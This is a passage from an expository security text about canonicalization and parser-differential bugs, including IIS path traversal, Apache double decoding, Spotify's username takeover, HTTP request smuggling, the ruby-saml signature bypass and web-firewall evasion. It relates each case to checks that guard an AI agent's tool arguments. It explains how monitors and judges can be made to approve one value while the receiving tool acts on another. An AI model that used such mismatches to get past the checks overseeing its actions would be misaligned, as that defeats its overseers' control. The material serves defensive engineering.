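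This works because verification uses only the inverse of s, the number whose product with s leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For example, if n = 13 and s = 4 (real values are far larger), the inverse is 10, because 4 × 10 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 1. The mirrored value is 13 − 4 = 9, and its inverse is 3, because 9 × 3 = 27 also leaves 1. Since 3 and −10 differ by 13, they count as the same number, so replacing s with n − s only changes the sign of the inverse. This flips a point on a curve vertically, but verification checks only the point's horizontal position, which doesn't change.

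The second version doesn't let anyone forge a signature on a new message, but it causes trouble where software identifies a transaction by its bytes. Bitcoin originally included the signature when it computed a transaction's identifier, so the same payment could appear under another identifier. Since August 2017, Bitcoin has supported a newer transaction format that leaves the signature out of that computation. A program that keeps a list of messages it has already processed, in effect a blocklist, can have a similar problem. If it compares bytes, a second code for an old message looks new, and the program may process the message twice.

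One extra rule, s ≤ n/2, fixes the problem in the signature itself. Exactly one number in every such pair satisfies it. In the small example, 4 passes and 9 doesn't. Ethereum enforces this rule for transactions. Bitcoin's common software produces signatures that follow it, but the network's rules don't require it.

Brömme argues that software verifying a signature should reject the larger value, not silently convert it to the smaller one. Converting it would give consistent results, but the software would still accept two codes for one object. Conversion is fine before signing, when nothing depends on the exact bytes. The same problem arises if an agent's check converts a value only for its own comparison and then sends the original to the tool, because the tool still has to interpret the unusual form.

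Comparing codes is unsafe when one code can stand for several objects. In August 2022, attackers took more than $190 million from Nomad, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. Nomad's software looked up each incoming message to check that it had been proved genuine. If the message was unknown, the lookup returned zero, the default for an empty entry. An update had accidentally marked zero as a confirmed value, so zero meant both "no record" and "confirmed", and the software accepted forged messages.

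This mistake is easy to make with tool arguments. An empty end date could mean that an event has no end or that the agent forgot to fill it in, and a spending limit of 0 could mean "no spending" or "no limit". A judge can't tell the two meanings apart by comparing the values more carefully, because both are written with the same characters.

Nearly all the examples Brömme collects from other fields are of several codes for one object. Brömme concludes only that engineers have studied the opposite failure less systematically, not that it is rarer.

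#### Where the framework stops

Brömme's two failures cover every case only if the set of valid codes and the definition of which objects count as the same are both fixed. That is a reasonable assumption for one program. With an agent, the check and the tool may each have their own decoder, and uniqueness within each decoder isn't enough.

Suppose, for example, that a program accepts dates only as day, month and four-digit year, in that order and with leading zeros. Every day then has exactly one code. The same is true of a program that puts the month first, so both formats satisfy the uniqueness condition. But if the check reads the day first and the tool reads the month first, the check can approve 3 April and the tool will use 4 March. The check and the tool also have to share a decoder, or at least decode every code that the check accepts to the same value.

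Brömme answers the objection that bytes are always unique by arguing that the danger begins when an application treats different bytes as the same, for example by ignoring capitalization, while another part of the system still depends on the exact bytes. Brömme therefore classifies data fields by risk. Fixed-size whole numbers are low risk, while free text, decimal numbers written as text, and lists whose order doesn't matter are high risk. The classification is for signed data on Ethereum, but tool arguments have the same weaknesses, since agents often send dates, names and paths as free text.

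### What internet engineers advise

Under *Uniform Resource Identifier (URI)* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the standard for web addresses, a program has to judge whether two addresses are equivalent by comparing them as text and applying any further rules it can justify. The more natural definition, that two addresses are equivalent if they identify the same resource, is impractical because a program can't compare two resources unless it fully knows or controls them.

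The stated aim is to "minimize false negatives while strictly avoiding false positives", so a comparison may be too strict but never too loose. The consequence, according to W3C's *URI comparison for resource identification*, is that two addresses refer to the same resource if they are the same string, and if they aren't, "you don't know".

Berners-Lee arranges the methods of comparison as a ladder. Each step up recognizes more equivalent addresses and takes more work:

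| Method | Addresses it can match | Knowledge it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the characters | Only identical ones | None |
| Apply the general syntax | "HTTP://www.EXAMPLE.com/" and "http://www.example.com/" | The grammar of all web addresses |
| Apply the scheme's rules | "http://example.com" and "http://example.com:80/" | How the "http" scheme works |
| Observe the server | "http://example.com/data" and "http://example.com/data/" | That the server redirects one to the other |

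The last column matters most for an argument check. A comparison can safely ignore a difference only when it is based on knowledge of the program that will receive the value. For example, it can ignore an added ":80" in an "http" address because port 80 is the default for "http". On the top step, a program treats two addresses as equivalent only after observing the server's behaviour, and only where common conventions support the conclusion.

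The standard also warns against normalizing too much. Berners-Lee does not allow the assumption that "http://example.com/?" and "http://example.com/" are equivalent, because the rules for "http" do not define the empty part after the question mark as meaningless. A person asked to ignore formatting would very likely ignore the question mark. An equivalence judge told to accept values that are "the same up to formatting" has no list of permitted differences unless someone writes one.

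People who agree on the ladder still disagree about which step to use. In a proposal to the maintainers of a newer web-address standard, Gibson (2022) pointed out that the standard's programming interfaces distinguish addresses that the HTTP standard calls equivalent. Distinguishing them is safe where a match grants permission, but two parts of one system can easily end up using different steps. Thaler warns that such inconsistencies can cause security problems even though each method is reasonable by itself.

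Thaler's advice is mostly for people who design new identifiers. The safest identifiers are "absolute" ones, which a program can compare byte by byte, such as an internet address in its binary form. Next are "definite" ones, which need some processing but have one agreed procedure. An IPv6 address, a newer kind of internet address, is definite when written as text because every correct program converts its many possible spellings to the same binary number. All other identifiers, typically including email addresses, are "indefinite".

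A specification that asks for an address in "standard dotted decimal" is ambiguous. Thaler found two standard ways to read an IPv4 address, one of which accepts only four decimal numbers while the other also accepts shorter forms and other number systems. The difference is harmless if the system rejects anything it considers invalid, but it can matter when a program fails to recognize an address and tries to read it as a name instead.

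A human reviewer cannot replace an agreed procedure for comparing values. Thaler considers visual inspection unreliable for security because some characters look alike. Software also cannot safely generate every spelling that a person would accept, such as "color" and "colour", because doing so could match names that belong to different people.

Berners-Lee also recommends applying security checks to a web address after the program has decoded any percent-encoding, which replaces a character with a percent sign and a numeric code. Thaler similarly advises checking that an identifier is valid during or after canonicalization. If the check comes first, a later conversion can produce a character that the check would have rejected.

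## How did normalization bugs arise on the web?

A web server takes the address in a visitor's request, works out which file it refers to and checks whether the visitor may have that file. Attackers can write the same file's name in many different ways in a web address.

In a file path, two dots stand for the parent folder, so "photos/../letters" leads into "photos", back out and into "letters". A server normally publishes one folder and everything inside it, but a path with enough of these double dots could lead out of that folder to the rest of the disk. Security engineers call this path traversal. *Encoding a Taxonomy of Web Attacks with Different-Length Vectors* (Álvarez and Petrović, 2018) describes it as the most common way to exploit canonicalization flaws.

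Percent-encoding lets attackers disguise the dots in a ".." step. An address can't contain a space, so the file "reports 2021.txt" has the address "reports%202021.txt", where "%20" is the code for a space. The rules also allow encoding characters that don't need it, such as letters and dots, so a file has many valid addresses. Even the simplest servers block plain ".." steps that lead outside the published folder, so attackers looked for spellings that the check would miss but the rest of the server would still treat as dots.

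### The right file with the wrong permissions

Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Server (IIS), had three well-documented bugs of this kind between August 2000 and May 2001. In the first and mildest, described in bulletin MS00-057 (Microsoft, 2000), a malformed address could make IIS find the correct file but treat it as being in a different folder and apply that folder's permissions.

Suppose a script called test.asp is in the folder "test2", which is inside "test1". Visitors may run scripts in "test2" but not read their code, while "test1" allows both. An attacker who requested the script using an address malformed in the right place would get the permissions of "test1" and could read the code. By moving the malformed part, the attacker could get the permissions of any folder above "test2", but not those of a neighbouring folder.

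The bug affected only scripts and similar files, and only where the folders in the address matched those on the disk. It helped an attacker only if a folder higher up had looser permissions. Microsoft's patch corrected the canonicalization so that IIS always applied the permissions of the folder that held the file.

### A check before the last decoding

The bug that Microsoft announced in October 2000 was far more serious. According to Microsoft's bulletin MS00-078 (2000), a visitor could reach any file on the same drive as the web folders if they knew its name and location. Under the default permissions, the visitor could also run almost any operating system command and upload new programs to the server.

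CERT/CC's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal* (2000) explains that IIS blocked "..", but the block failed if the attacker wrote the path with certain Unicode characters. (CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports of security flaws. Unicode is the standard that gives every character a number.) Reilly, who worked on the IIS team at the time, recalls in *Path Traversal Attacks* (2021) that IIS recognized and defended against the ordinary percent-encoding of a slash, but the attackers used a longer encoding of the same slash.

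That longer encoding relies on UTF-8, a common way of storing Unicode text that uses one to four bytes per character. The one-byte form has room for seven binary digits and the two-byte form for eleven. The letter "A" is number 65, or 1000001 in binary, so it fits in one byte. But a program could also pad the number with zeros to 00001000001 and put it in two bytes, just as 65 can be written as 0065. A slash also fits in one byte, so it can be padded the same way.

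The standard forbids this. *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646* (Yergeau, 2003) allows only one valid encoding for each character and requires decoders to protect against the others. The 1998 version already warned about parsers that check the encoded text and then interpret invalid sequences as characters, according to a coding guide from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). In Brömme's terms, UTF-8 as specified met the uniqueness condition, but the decoder in IIS accepted a second encoding of the slash.

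IIS also checked the path before decoding these characters, according to an analysis published by GIAC, which certifies security specialists. The check found no slash, and the decoder then produced one. In an exchange archived by Unicode (2000), Florian Weimer blamed both the timing of the check and the poor decoder. Fixing either would have stopped this attack, since a strict decoder would have rejected the padded slash and a later check would have detected it.

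The August patch for the permissions bug made IIS treat the malformed address as invalid. This also blocked the October attack, although Microsoft calls the two bugs "completely different", with different causes. Rejecting malformed input outright can protect against attacks that use it in ways nobody has found yet.

Many administrators had not installed the patch. According to Microsoft (2008), the October bug became one of the routes by which the Nimda worm spread. Microsoft wrote that post because the same kind of bug had been discovered in another web server, Apache Tomcat, eight years after the IIS case.

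### One decoding too many

In May 2001, Microsoft announced a third bug, in the bulletin MS01-026. AusCERT's *Superfluous Decoding Operation Could Allow Command Execution via IIS* (2001) reproduces the bulletin's text. When IIS received a request to run a script or another program, it decoded the request into canonical form and then ran its security checks, which was the right order. But it then needlessly decoded the result a second time and acted on the newly decoded version.

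Openwall's *Apache httpd 2.4.50 post mortem* (2021), a maintainer's account of a later bug in another server, gives a harmless example of what a second decoding does. The code for a percent sign is "%25", and the code for "&" is "%26".

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| As received | 10%2526lemons |
| After one decoding | 10%26lemons |
| After two decodings | 10&lemons |

A check that looks for "&" after the first decoding finds nothing, because the text contains only a percent sign and digits. The second decoding turns these into the forbidden "&". On IIS, attackers could hide parts of a path this way and again run commands outside the web folders.

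CERT/CC's *Superfluous Decoding Vulnerability in IIS* (2001) points out that intruders could bypass the checks in IIS but not the permissions that the file system enforced. The attack didn't work on the file system because it checked the name it was about to open, after all the decoding was done. This protection was incomplete, because the default permissions on many system files were permissive.

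### Canonicalize first, then change nothing

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of software flaws maintained by the non-profit MITRE, has an entry for the type of bug seen in October 2000. *CWE-180* covers programs that validate an input before they canonicalize it, and illustrates the mistake with a few lines of Java.

Suppose a program should open only files in "/safe_dir/". It checks that the path starts with those characters and then converts the path to canonical form. The input "/safe_dir/../" passes the check but becomes "/", the root directory, when converted. The repaired program converts the path first, so the check fails because "/" does not start with "/safe_dir/", and the program refuses the input.

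This gives the usual rule, "canonicalize first, then validate". The IIS bug of 2001 shows that the rule is incomplete, because IIS followed it and was still vulnerable. Let x be the text before the decoding step that caused the trouble, and D(x) the result of decoding it once:

| | Text the server checked | Text the server used |
|---|---|---|
| IIS, October 2000 | x | D(x) |
| IIS, May 2001 | D(x) | D(D(x)) |
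| Safe design | D(x) | D(x) |

In both bugs, the server checked one text and used another. Checking later helps only if nothing changes the text afterwards. MITRE therefore adds in the same entry that an application must not decode the same input twice.

Each decoding removes one layer of percent-encoding, so the receiver has to decode exactly as many times as the sender encoded. Decoding until the text stops changing, and only then checking it, would be safe if no later step decoded the text further, but it would give wrong results. For example, a file can be named "10%26lemons", percent sign included. Its correct address is "10%2526lemons", but a server that kept decoding could never reach this file, because it would look for "10&lemons" instead.

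MITRE lists double decoding as *CWE-174* and describes the flaw as "probably under-studied". It still occurs, and the most recent case in GCVE's *Double Decoding of the Same Data*, a public list of vulnerabilities sorted by type, dates from October 2026. In that case, Hono, a framework for building websites, decoded file paths twice, so an attacker without an account could skip the checks a site had attached to certain addresses. The developers fixed the flaw in version 4.13.11.

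### Many names for one file

A file can still have several names after every layer of encoding is removed. The operating system may ignore the difference between capital and lowercase letters, as Windows usually does, or supply a second, shorter name for the same folder. A file can also be reached through a symbolic link, an entry on the disk that redirects to another location. A link called "/safe_dir/notes" might lead to a private folder elsewhere, and a program can't tell without checking the file system. The standard Apache configuration on Debian, a version of Linux, lets the web server follow such links.

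Checking only the start of a path can also let in the wrong folder. MITRE's Java example checks for "/safe_dir/", and without the final slash it would accept a neighbouring folder called "/safe_dir_old".

Relative names cause the opposite problem, where one name can match several files. IIS 5.0 kept a table of system files that it ran with high privileges, and some entries gave only a relative name. Microsoft reported that any file with a matching name would run with the same privileges, wherever it was. Brömme found this kind of failure, in which one code stands for more than one object, less often in the literature.

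MITRE advises against basing decisions on the names of files that can have alternative names. Programs often have no choice, and Git illustrates what they must do in that case.

#### Git and the protected folder

Git is the program most software developers use to share code and track changes to it. Each project has a hidden folder called ".git", where Git keeps its settings, including shortcuts for commands. Anyone who can overwrite the settings file, ".git/config", can make an ordinary Git command do something else. Git therefore rejected projects that contained their own ".git/config", which would have overwritten the user's.

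In December 2014, the Git developers announced that their filter missed other spellings. Hamano (2014), in *Git v2.2.1 (and updates to older maintenance tracks)*, describes three kinds:

- A name with different capitals, such as ".Git", leads to the same folder on a typical Mac or Windows computer.
- Windows also accepts an automatically shortened form of the name.
- The Mac file system of the time ignored certain invisible Unicode characters, so a name that contained one still led to ".git".

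In each case, Git compared the name with ".git", found a difference and wrote the file. The file system then treated the two names as the same and replaced the user's settings. In *Git vulnerability with .gitconfig*, Harry (2014) thought the risk was smaller than it sounded, because an attacker needed permission to add files to a project that the victim downloads. That requirement offers some protection inside a company, but less to someone who downloads a stranger's project, because the project's owner already has that permission.

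Git's filter was a blocklist, so it could safely block more names than necessary. Git now refuses ".Git" in any mixture of capitals, even on Linux, where the name would be harmless. Hardly anyone needs a folder with that name, so the false matches rarely cause problems. Git rejects the shortened Windows names and names with invisible characters on the systems they affect, and users of other systems can turn on the same protection.

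Websites that host projects added a second barrier. *Vulnerability announced* (GitHub, 2014) reports that GitHub began rejecting such projects when users uploaded them and scanned everything already on its site. GitHub's own servers were not vulnerable, but they could have passed a malicious project on to computers that were. A hosting site can't tell which file system the next user has, so it must apply the rules of the strictest one.

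### When normalizing twice gives a different name

Unicode also allows the letter "é" to be written as a single character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. Yergeau warns that such alternative spellings may cause security problems wherever software matches names, even though UTF-8 gives each sequence of characters only one encoding. The usual remedy is Unicode normalization, which converts equivalent sequences to the same form.

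The music service Spotify discovered such a bug when a user reported on its support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged him to try it on the manager's own account. Within minutes, the user had added a playlist to that account and changed its password.

Spotify let people choose names with characters from any alphabet, and converted each name to a canonical form to stop two users from having names that looked alike. "BigBird" and "bigbird" both became "bigbird", so only one person could register either. The company's engineers, who told the story in 2013, some years after the event, used that name as an example. The attack worked like this:

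1. Someone already has the account "bigbird". The attacker registers the same name in small raised capitals, ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, which are separate Unicode characters.
2. Spotify's software converts the new name once and gets "BIGBIRD". Nobody has that canonical name, so the registration succeeds.
3. The attacker asks to reset the password of the new account. The software converts the name once, finds "BIGBIRD" and sends a link to the attacker's email address.
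4. The attacker follows the link and chooses a password. The software now converts "BIGBIRD" again, gets "bigbird" and sets the new password on the victim's account.

The conversion was supposed to be idempotent, which means that doing it twice gives the same result as doing it once. If K is the conversion, then for every name x

K(K(x)) = K(x)

Changing letters to lower case has this property, because a second pass changes nothing. Any part of a large system can therefore convert a name safely, even if another part has already converted it. Percent-decoding doesn't have the property and isn't meant to, so IIS had to decode exactly once. Spotify's name conversion was meant to have it, so repeating the conversion should have been safe.

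Spotify's conversion followed a published specification, as implemented in a software library called Twisted. The specification covered only the characters in Unicode 3.2, which didn't include the raised capitals. With an earlier version of Python, the library stopped with an error when given one of these characters. After a Python update, it accepted the character and returned a half-converted name. The update had removed an error that Spotify's security depended on, although nobody had changed Spotify's own code or the rule in the specification.

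The engineers closed registration, then reopened it a few hours later with a temporary rule that a new name x must already be in canonical form, x = K(x). This also ruled out "BigBird" because of its capitals. The permanent fix applied the conversion twice and rejected a name only if the second result differed from the first, which allowed "BigBird" again but still rejected names with raised capitals. The engineers chose this over a new canonical form because the old one was stored in several databases and changing it would have been a lot of work. Attackers had taken over a handful of accounts, which were easy to find because each attacker's own account had a wrongly converted name.

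Spotify also used the same comparison to reject names at registration and to open accounts at login, where an overly loose match is dangerous. The IETF's *Preparation, Enforcement, and Comparison of Internationalized Strings Representing Usernames and Passwords* warns that treating a superscript "¹" as an ordinary "1" would be dangerous in almost any application because it would cause false acceptances.

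### Apache's incomplete repair

Twenty years after the IIS bugs, a similar sequence of events occurred in Apache, one of the most widely used web servers. In July 2021, its developers replaced the function that normalizes URL paths, and the new function appeared in version 2.4.49 that September, as Censys' *CVE-2021-41773* recounts. Two weeks later, engineer Ash Daulton reported that the new function allowed path traversal. Attackers were already exploiting the flaw by the time Apache published its advisory.

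Apache decodes an address in two stages because some of its access rules apply to addresses and others to folders on the disk. If an administrator protects the address "/private", the rule must also work when a visitor encodes one of the letters. So the server first decodes ordinary characters, such as letters and dots, and checks the address rules. It decodes the rest, such as spaces, when it needs the file name. "Decode exactly once" therefore applies to each character, even if the server makes two passes.

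In version 2.4.49, the first stage decoded dots that an attacker had encoded, but left the resulting ".." segments in the path. It should have resolved them and refused the request if they led above the top folder. If the administrator had mapped the address to a folder elsewhere on the disk, a later step resolved the ".." segments to a location outside that folder.

Version 2.4.50 fixed the reported case, but other researchers read the code and found a second way to exploit it. *CVE-2021-42013* (Eissing, 2021) attributed this to an insufficient fix. The first stage accepted an invalid percent sequence and decoded it into text that looked like encoded dots. That text passed some checks, and the second stage then decoded it into "..". Like the IIS bug of 2001, this one came from decoding input twice, and it too might let an attacker run commands where the server could run scripts.

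Version 2.4.51 came out two days after the second report. It rejects the invalid sequence, and its second stage no longer decodes characters that the first stage produced. If an attacker sends a correctly encoded version of the same text, Apache looks for a file with a percent sign in its name and doesn't find one.

Opinions differed on how dangerous the flaw was. Reilly quotes a post that counted more than 112,000 servers running version 2.4.49. The maintainer argues on Openwall that the flaw affected far fewer servers than the media suggested, because most Linux packages configure Apache to refuse files outside the web folder. Both claims can be true, since the version number doesn't show how a server is configured. Unless an administrator had removed the default rule, Apache applied it to the final file path and blocked the traversal that earlier checks had missed, as had happened with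 IIS.

The developers considered going back to the old function but decided to keep the new one and add tests, because they didn't want code in such a central place that nobody dared to touch. Reilly, who had rewritten the address handling for a later version of IIS in 2002 and built a large set of tests for it, was surprised that Apache didn't already have a thorough set. The function has since had at least one more bug. Apache's *ap_normalize_path bug* describes a fault in version 2.4.66 that a maintainer confirmed but did not consider a vulnerability.

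### Classes, assumptions and repairs

Each of these bugs arose inside one program or between a program and the file system. Separate programs that interpret the same input differently can cause the same kind of harm.

| Class | Case | Broken assumption | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly resolved name | IIS, August 2000 | The folder whose permissions apply is the one that holds the file | Correct the resolution |
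| Check before decoding | IIS, October 2000 | Text that passes the check will mean the same later | Decode first, and reject invalid encodings |
| Double decoding | IIS, 2001; Apache 2.4.50 | The text stays the same after the check | Decode each character once, and use the text that passed |
| Incomplete normalization | Apache 2.4.49 | A normalized path has no ".." left in it | Resolve ".." after decoding, and refuse access by default |
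| Prefix comparison | MITRE's Java example | A path that starts in a folder stays there | Compare the canonical path, including the final slash |
| Alternative file names | Git, 2014 | Only one spelling leads to the protected folder | Block every spelling that a user's file system might accept |
| Unstable Unicode normalization | Spotify | Converting a name twice is the same as converting it once | Reject names for which this is false |

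## What happens when two parsers read one input differently?

Most of the web bugs described so far arose inside one program, so its developers could fix them alone. But the check and the program behind it often come from different developers. When the two parse an input differently, which is called a parser differential, a harmful input can get through even if each program follows its own rules.

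### The monitor has to predict the receiver

Network engineers faced this problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which copy passing network traffic and search it for signs of known attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that such a system has to predict how the receiving machine will process the data, working from the data alone.

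Networks sometimes split data into fragments, each marked with its position, and the receiver reassembles them. If two fragments overlap and differ, the receiver has to choose between them. Windows NT and Solaris always kept the older data, while Linux and several versions of Unix used the newer data in some kinds of overlap. The same fragments could therefore be read as "ten" on one machine and "two" on another. A monitor for both machines has to account for each machine's operating system, much as a check for two calendar tools has to account for each tool's date format.

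Even that may not be enough, because a machine that has run out of memory discards packets, and a packet can expire between the monitor and its destination. The monitor cannot predict either event from the packet alone.

Attackers can exploit a monitor that wrongly predicts which packets the receiver will accept. Ptacek and Newsham call it an insertion attack when the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects, and an evasion attack when the monitor rejects a packet that the receiver accepts. If the monitor searches for the word "forbidden", an attacker can hide the word by adding an extra letter that only the monitor accepts, or by sending one of the word's letters in a packet that only the receiver accepts.

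A stricter monitor rejects more bad packets, which makes insertion harder, but every packet it wrongly rejects gives an attacker a chance to evade it. A more tolerant monitor is harder to evade but more vulnerable to insertion. No level of strictness is right in general, because the monitor has to accept the same packets as the receiver.

Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products by sending a well-known web attack to a machine that recorded what it received. One of the four was a general monitoring engine, not a finished detection system. All four detected the attack when it arrived normally but missed it when it arrived in fragments. The strictest product resisted all three insertion tests but missed an attack that the target machine accepted in the first packet of a connection. These versions are long obsolete, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

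### Where does one request end?

A large website usually has a gateway, a server that filters visitors' requests and forwards them to the server that produces the pages. To save time, the gateway may send many visitors' requests over one connection, one directly after another. The server behind it then has to work out where each request ends.

*The HTTP Garden* (Kallus, Anantharaman et al., 2024) explains how an attacker can exploit this. In HTTP/1.1, still the most popular version of the web's main protocol, a request can give the length of its content in two ways. It can state the total number of bytes, or send the content in chunks, each preceded by its length, and finish with a chunk of length zero.

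Suppose the gateway reads the length of a request's content as 500 bytes and the server reads it as 300. The gateway forwards all 500 bytes as the content of one request. The server stops after 300 and treats the remaining 200 as the start of a new request. If the attacker has written those 200 bytes as a request, the server carries it out, even though the gateway never checked it against its rules. Security researchers call this request smuggling.

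A smuggled request can reach pages that the gateway was supposed to block. It can also affect other visitors, because HTTP/1.1 matches responses to requests only by their order. One extra request shifts the order, so a visitor may receive a page meant for someone else.

Programs can interpret even plain numbers differently. One popular web server used a library function that treats numbers with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it read "010" as eight, while gateways in front of it read ten. The HTTP standards allow gateways to leave the zero in place, so the gateway HAProxy already complied, but its developers started removing the zero when they learned that this would protect the web server.

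Python's standard function for reading whole numbers has a similar problem. Since version 3.6, it has accepted underscores between digits, as in "1_000", which HTTP does not allow. A Python update could therefore make web servers that relied on the function vulnerable, much as one did with Spotify. Kallus and colleagues found that neither C nor Python has a standard function that accepts only the digits HTTP permits.

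A cache and the server behind it can read the same web address differently, which can cause problems even without a smuggled request. If the cache reads an address as the home page and the server reads it as a page that doesn't exist, the cache stores the server's error message as the home page. Visitors then get the error until the stored copy expires.

Agents send tool arguments as JSON, and a JSON object can contain the same name twice with different values. The JSON standard advises against this but doesn't specify how a receiver should handle it. Many parsers keep the last value, while others keep the first or reject the object. If a check used the first "amount" and a payment tool used the last, the check would approve one sum and the tool would transfer another.

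Request smuggling is still a problem. Kettle's *HTTP/1.1 must die* argued in August 2025 that six years of attempted fixes had hidden the flaw without removing it, and that websites should move to HTTP/2 or later. Jeffries's *What about http 1 must die?* (2025), a reply on the mailing list of the caching program Squid, said that the work mostly listed theoretical flaws, and that software which follows HTTP's security requirements avoids a number of them. Jeffries may be right about those requirements, but the flaws were not merely theoretical, since Kettle reports critical vulnerabilities that exposed tens of millions of websites. Affected companies paid more than $200,000 in rewards for the research in two weeks.

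### A valid signature on the wrong text

Two parsers inside one program can cause the same trouble. Ruby-saml is a library that lets a website accept logins from an organization's central sign-on service. The service names the user in a document written in XML, a text format that labels each element with tags. The document reaches the website through the user's own browser, so it needs a signature to stop the user from changing the name.

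The signature is indirect. The sign-on service puts the element that names the user, called the assertion, into canonical form and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. It places the hash in a small section of the document and signs that section. Let a be the assertion, K(a) its canonical form, H the hash function and S the signed section. The website should accept the login only if

H(K(a)) = the hash in S, and the signature on S is valid

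Both conditions must refer to the same S. In ruby-saml they could refer to different sections, as GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains. The library used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, and switched between them during the check:

| Part of the document | Parser that read it |
|---|---|
| Assertion | Nokogiri |
| Hash to compare with the assertion | REXML |
| Section to check against the signature | Nokogiri |
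| Signature | REXML |

Two researchers independently noticed this while reviewing the code, and each found a way to write a document in which the parsers selected different signature elements. Given such a document, the library verified a genuine section, S, against its genuine signature. It then checked a forged assertion against a matching hash in another section, S′. Both checks succeeded, even though the signature did not cover S′.

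An attacker needed one valid signature from the organization to log in as anyone, and that signature could come from the attacker's own ordinary account. GitHub was only considering the library at the time, but it found that GitLab, another code-sharing site, was vulnerable.

The developers released a fix in March 2025. It kept both parsers, because removing one would have broken other software that relied on the library. According to GitHub, the deeper fault was that the library did not link the hash to the signature. If it had taken the hash from the section it had just verified, it would have been secure against this attack even with two parsers. As with the web server bugs, a program should use the text that passed the check.

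GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) reports that the fix was incomplete in ruby-saml versions up to 1.12.4, although version 1.18.0 is not affected. Averlon's *CVE-2025-66568* describes another flaw, in the canonicalization itself. The underlying XML library could return an empty string for invalid XML, and ruby-saml hashed that string as though the conversion had worked. Different documents that caused the error therefore had the same hash, so the signature was no longer tied to any particular text. To prevent this, a check that relies on canonical forms has to stop when the conversion fails. A bug in the same XML library also let forged logins into a PHP program, according to SimpleSAMLphp's *Signature bypass vulnerability* (2025).

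### How common are the differences?

Kallus and colleagues searched systematically for such differences. Their test system, the HTTP Garden, includes more than 30 web servers and about 20 gateways, caches and cloud services. It uses differential fuzzing: making many small changes to an input, sending each version to several programs and looking for different results. Each server returned its interpretation of the request, including the address, headers and content. For some servers, the system also recorded which parts of the code had run, and it prioritised requests that ran new combinations of those parts when choosing which to change further.

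Most differences are harmless, so the system discards those that the HTTP standards permit. It also discards those that no gateway preserves, because gateways often rewrite an unusual request into a form that all the servers read the same way. A person then examines the remaining differences and tries to turn them into working attacks.

The team found 122 distinct differences and considered 39 of them exploitable. Developers had patched 68 of the 122 by the time of the paper. The counts depend on which products the team chose, but Kallus and colleagues say that substantial differences exist between nearly all pairs of HTTP/1.1 programs. One reason is that the standards define a formal grammar only for what a sender may produce and leave receivers mostly free in how they interpret malformed messages.

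Earlier tools had looked for such flaws by passing a gateway's output to a reference parser. This method can miss an attack if the reference parser reads the output differently than the gateway does. Kallus and colleagues therefore also recorded how the servers behind the gateways read each request.

In one attack, a server accepted an unusual line ending that three gateways passed on. Google and Akamai, which ran two of the gateways, each changed their software, but the team found that neither change stopped the attack. In another case, OpenBSD's gateway checked a request's length and then altered it, so attackers could smuggle requests to any server behind the gateway, even one with no fault of its own. IIS made the same mistake with its last decoding step.

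A parsing difference can also be harmless for years and become dangerous when someone installs a new product beside the old one. Some researchers had concluded that nobody should be held responsible for such combinations. Kallus and colleagues argue that every developer involved should be, because each had a standard to follow.

#### Firewalls and the applications behind them

A web application firewall is closer to a guard for tool calls, since it is meant to judge whether a request is safe. It extracts fields from each request, compares them with rules and blocks the request if a rule matches. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) tested five such firewalls in front of popular web frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build websites.

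Akhavani and colleagues tried to get attacks past firewalls by altering only the structure around the harmful text, whereas attackers usually disguise the text itself. They chose attacks so simple that every firewall blocked them in a normal request. They then altered the structure of requests in JSON, XML and multipart, a format that websites use for forms and file uploads.

In a multipart form, the sender chooses a piece of text to separate the parts and declares it in a header. An older standard lets the sender split that declaration into several pieces. In one of the team's examples, the firewall used an unsplit declaration and ignored the split one, while the framework joined the pieces and got a different separator. The two programs then divided the form at different places, and only the framework found the part containing the attack.

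The team sent 373,670 requests. It counted a success only if the request passed the firewall and the framework then extracted the harmful text. This matters because firewalls let through many malformed requests that no framework can read, and counting those could have made more than half of the altered requests look like successes. After removing changes that weren't needed, the team had 1,207 distinct bypasses across the pairs of firewall and framework:

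| Format | Bypasses |
|---|---|
| JSON | 557 |
| Multipart | 351 |
| XML | 299 |

Every framework was vulnerable behind at least one firewall. The abstract mentions bypasses across all five firewalls, but the results show none for Amazon's, so the bypasses in the other four were avoidable. All five firewalls ran with their default settings, and the results date from around July 2024. Microsoft has since moved to newer rules that it says address the flaws.

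An attacker can sometimes choose the format too. The team collected 100 password-reset pages and could test about half of them. More than 90% of the websites tested accepted multipart in place of the simpler encoding that most of them normally used. A firewall therefore has to understand every format the application accepts, including formats the application's own pages never send.

#### Rewriting the request before anyone reads it

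As a remedy, Akhavani and colleagues built HTTP-Normalizer, a program that sits in front of the firewall. It reads each multipart request with a strict parser generated from the standards' grammar. It rejects any request that is malformed or uses an obsolete feature. Otherwise, it stores only the necessary parts and writes a new request from them in a single style.

The stored data can't represent malformed or obsolete elements, so the new request can't contain them. The firewall and the framework then both receive the new request instead of the original.

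The team tried 63 multipart bypasses, covering all 12 types it had found. The normalizer rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. The normalizer also accepted all the valid examples that the team took from three other projects' test suites.

That is good evidence for the method, but it covers only part of the problem. The program doesn't handle JSON or XML, which account for 856 of the 1,207 bypasses, although according to the abstract it stopped every bypass attempt in the paper. The team also didn't measure its speed or test it on ordinary traffic, which would show how often its strictness leads it to reject legitimate but slightly malformed requests.

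### Should a parser forgive mistakes?

Jon Postel, who edited many early internet standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. This became known as the robustness principle. Early standards were often ambiguous, and programs from different teams could communicate more easily if they tolerated each other's small departures from the standard.

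By 2005, researchers had shown that attackers could exploit small differences in how programs handle HTTP. Ben Laurie, quoted in *Liberal vs. Conservative* (2005), called liberal acceptance the root of the problem and suggested revisiting that principle. Programs that repair a malformed message may each repair it differently, but nobody can exploit the message if every program rejects it.

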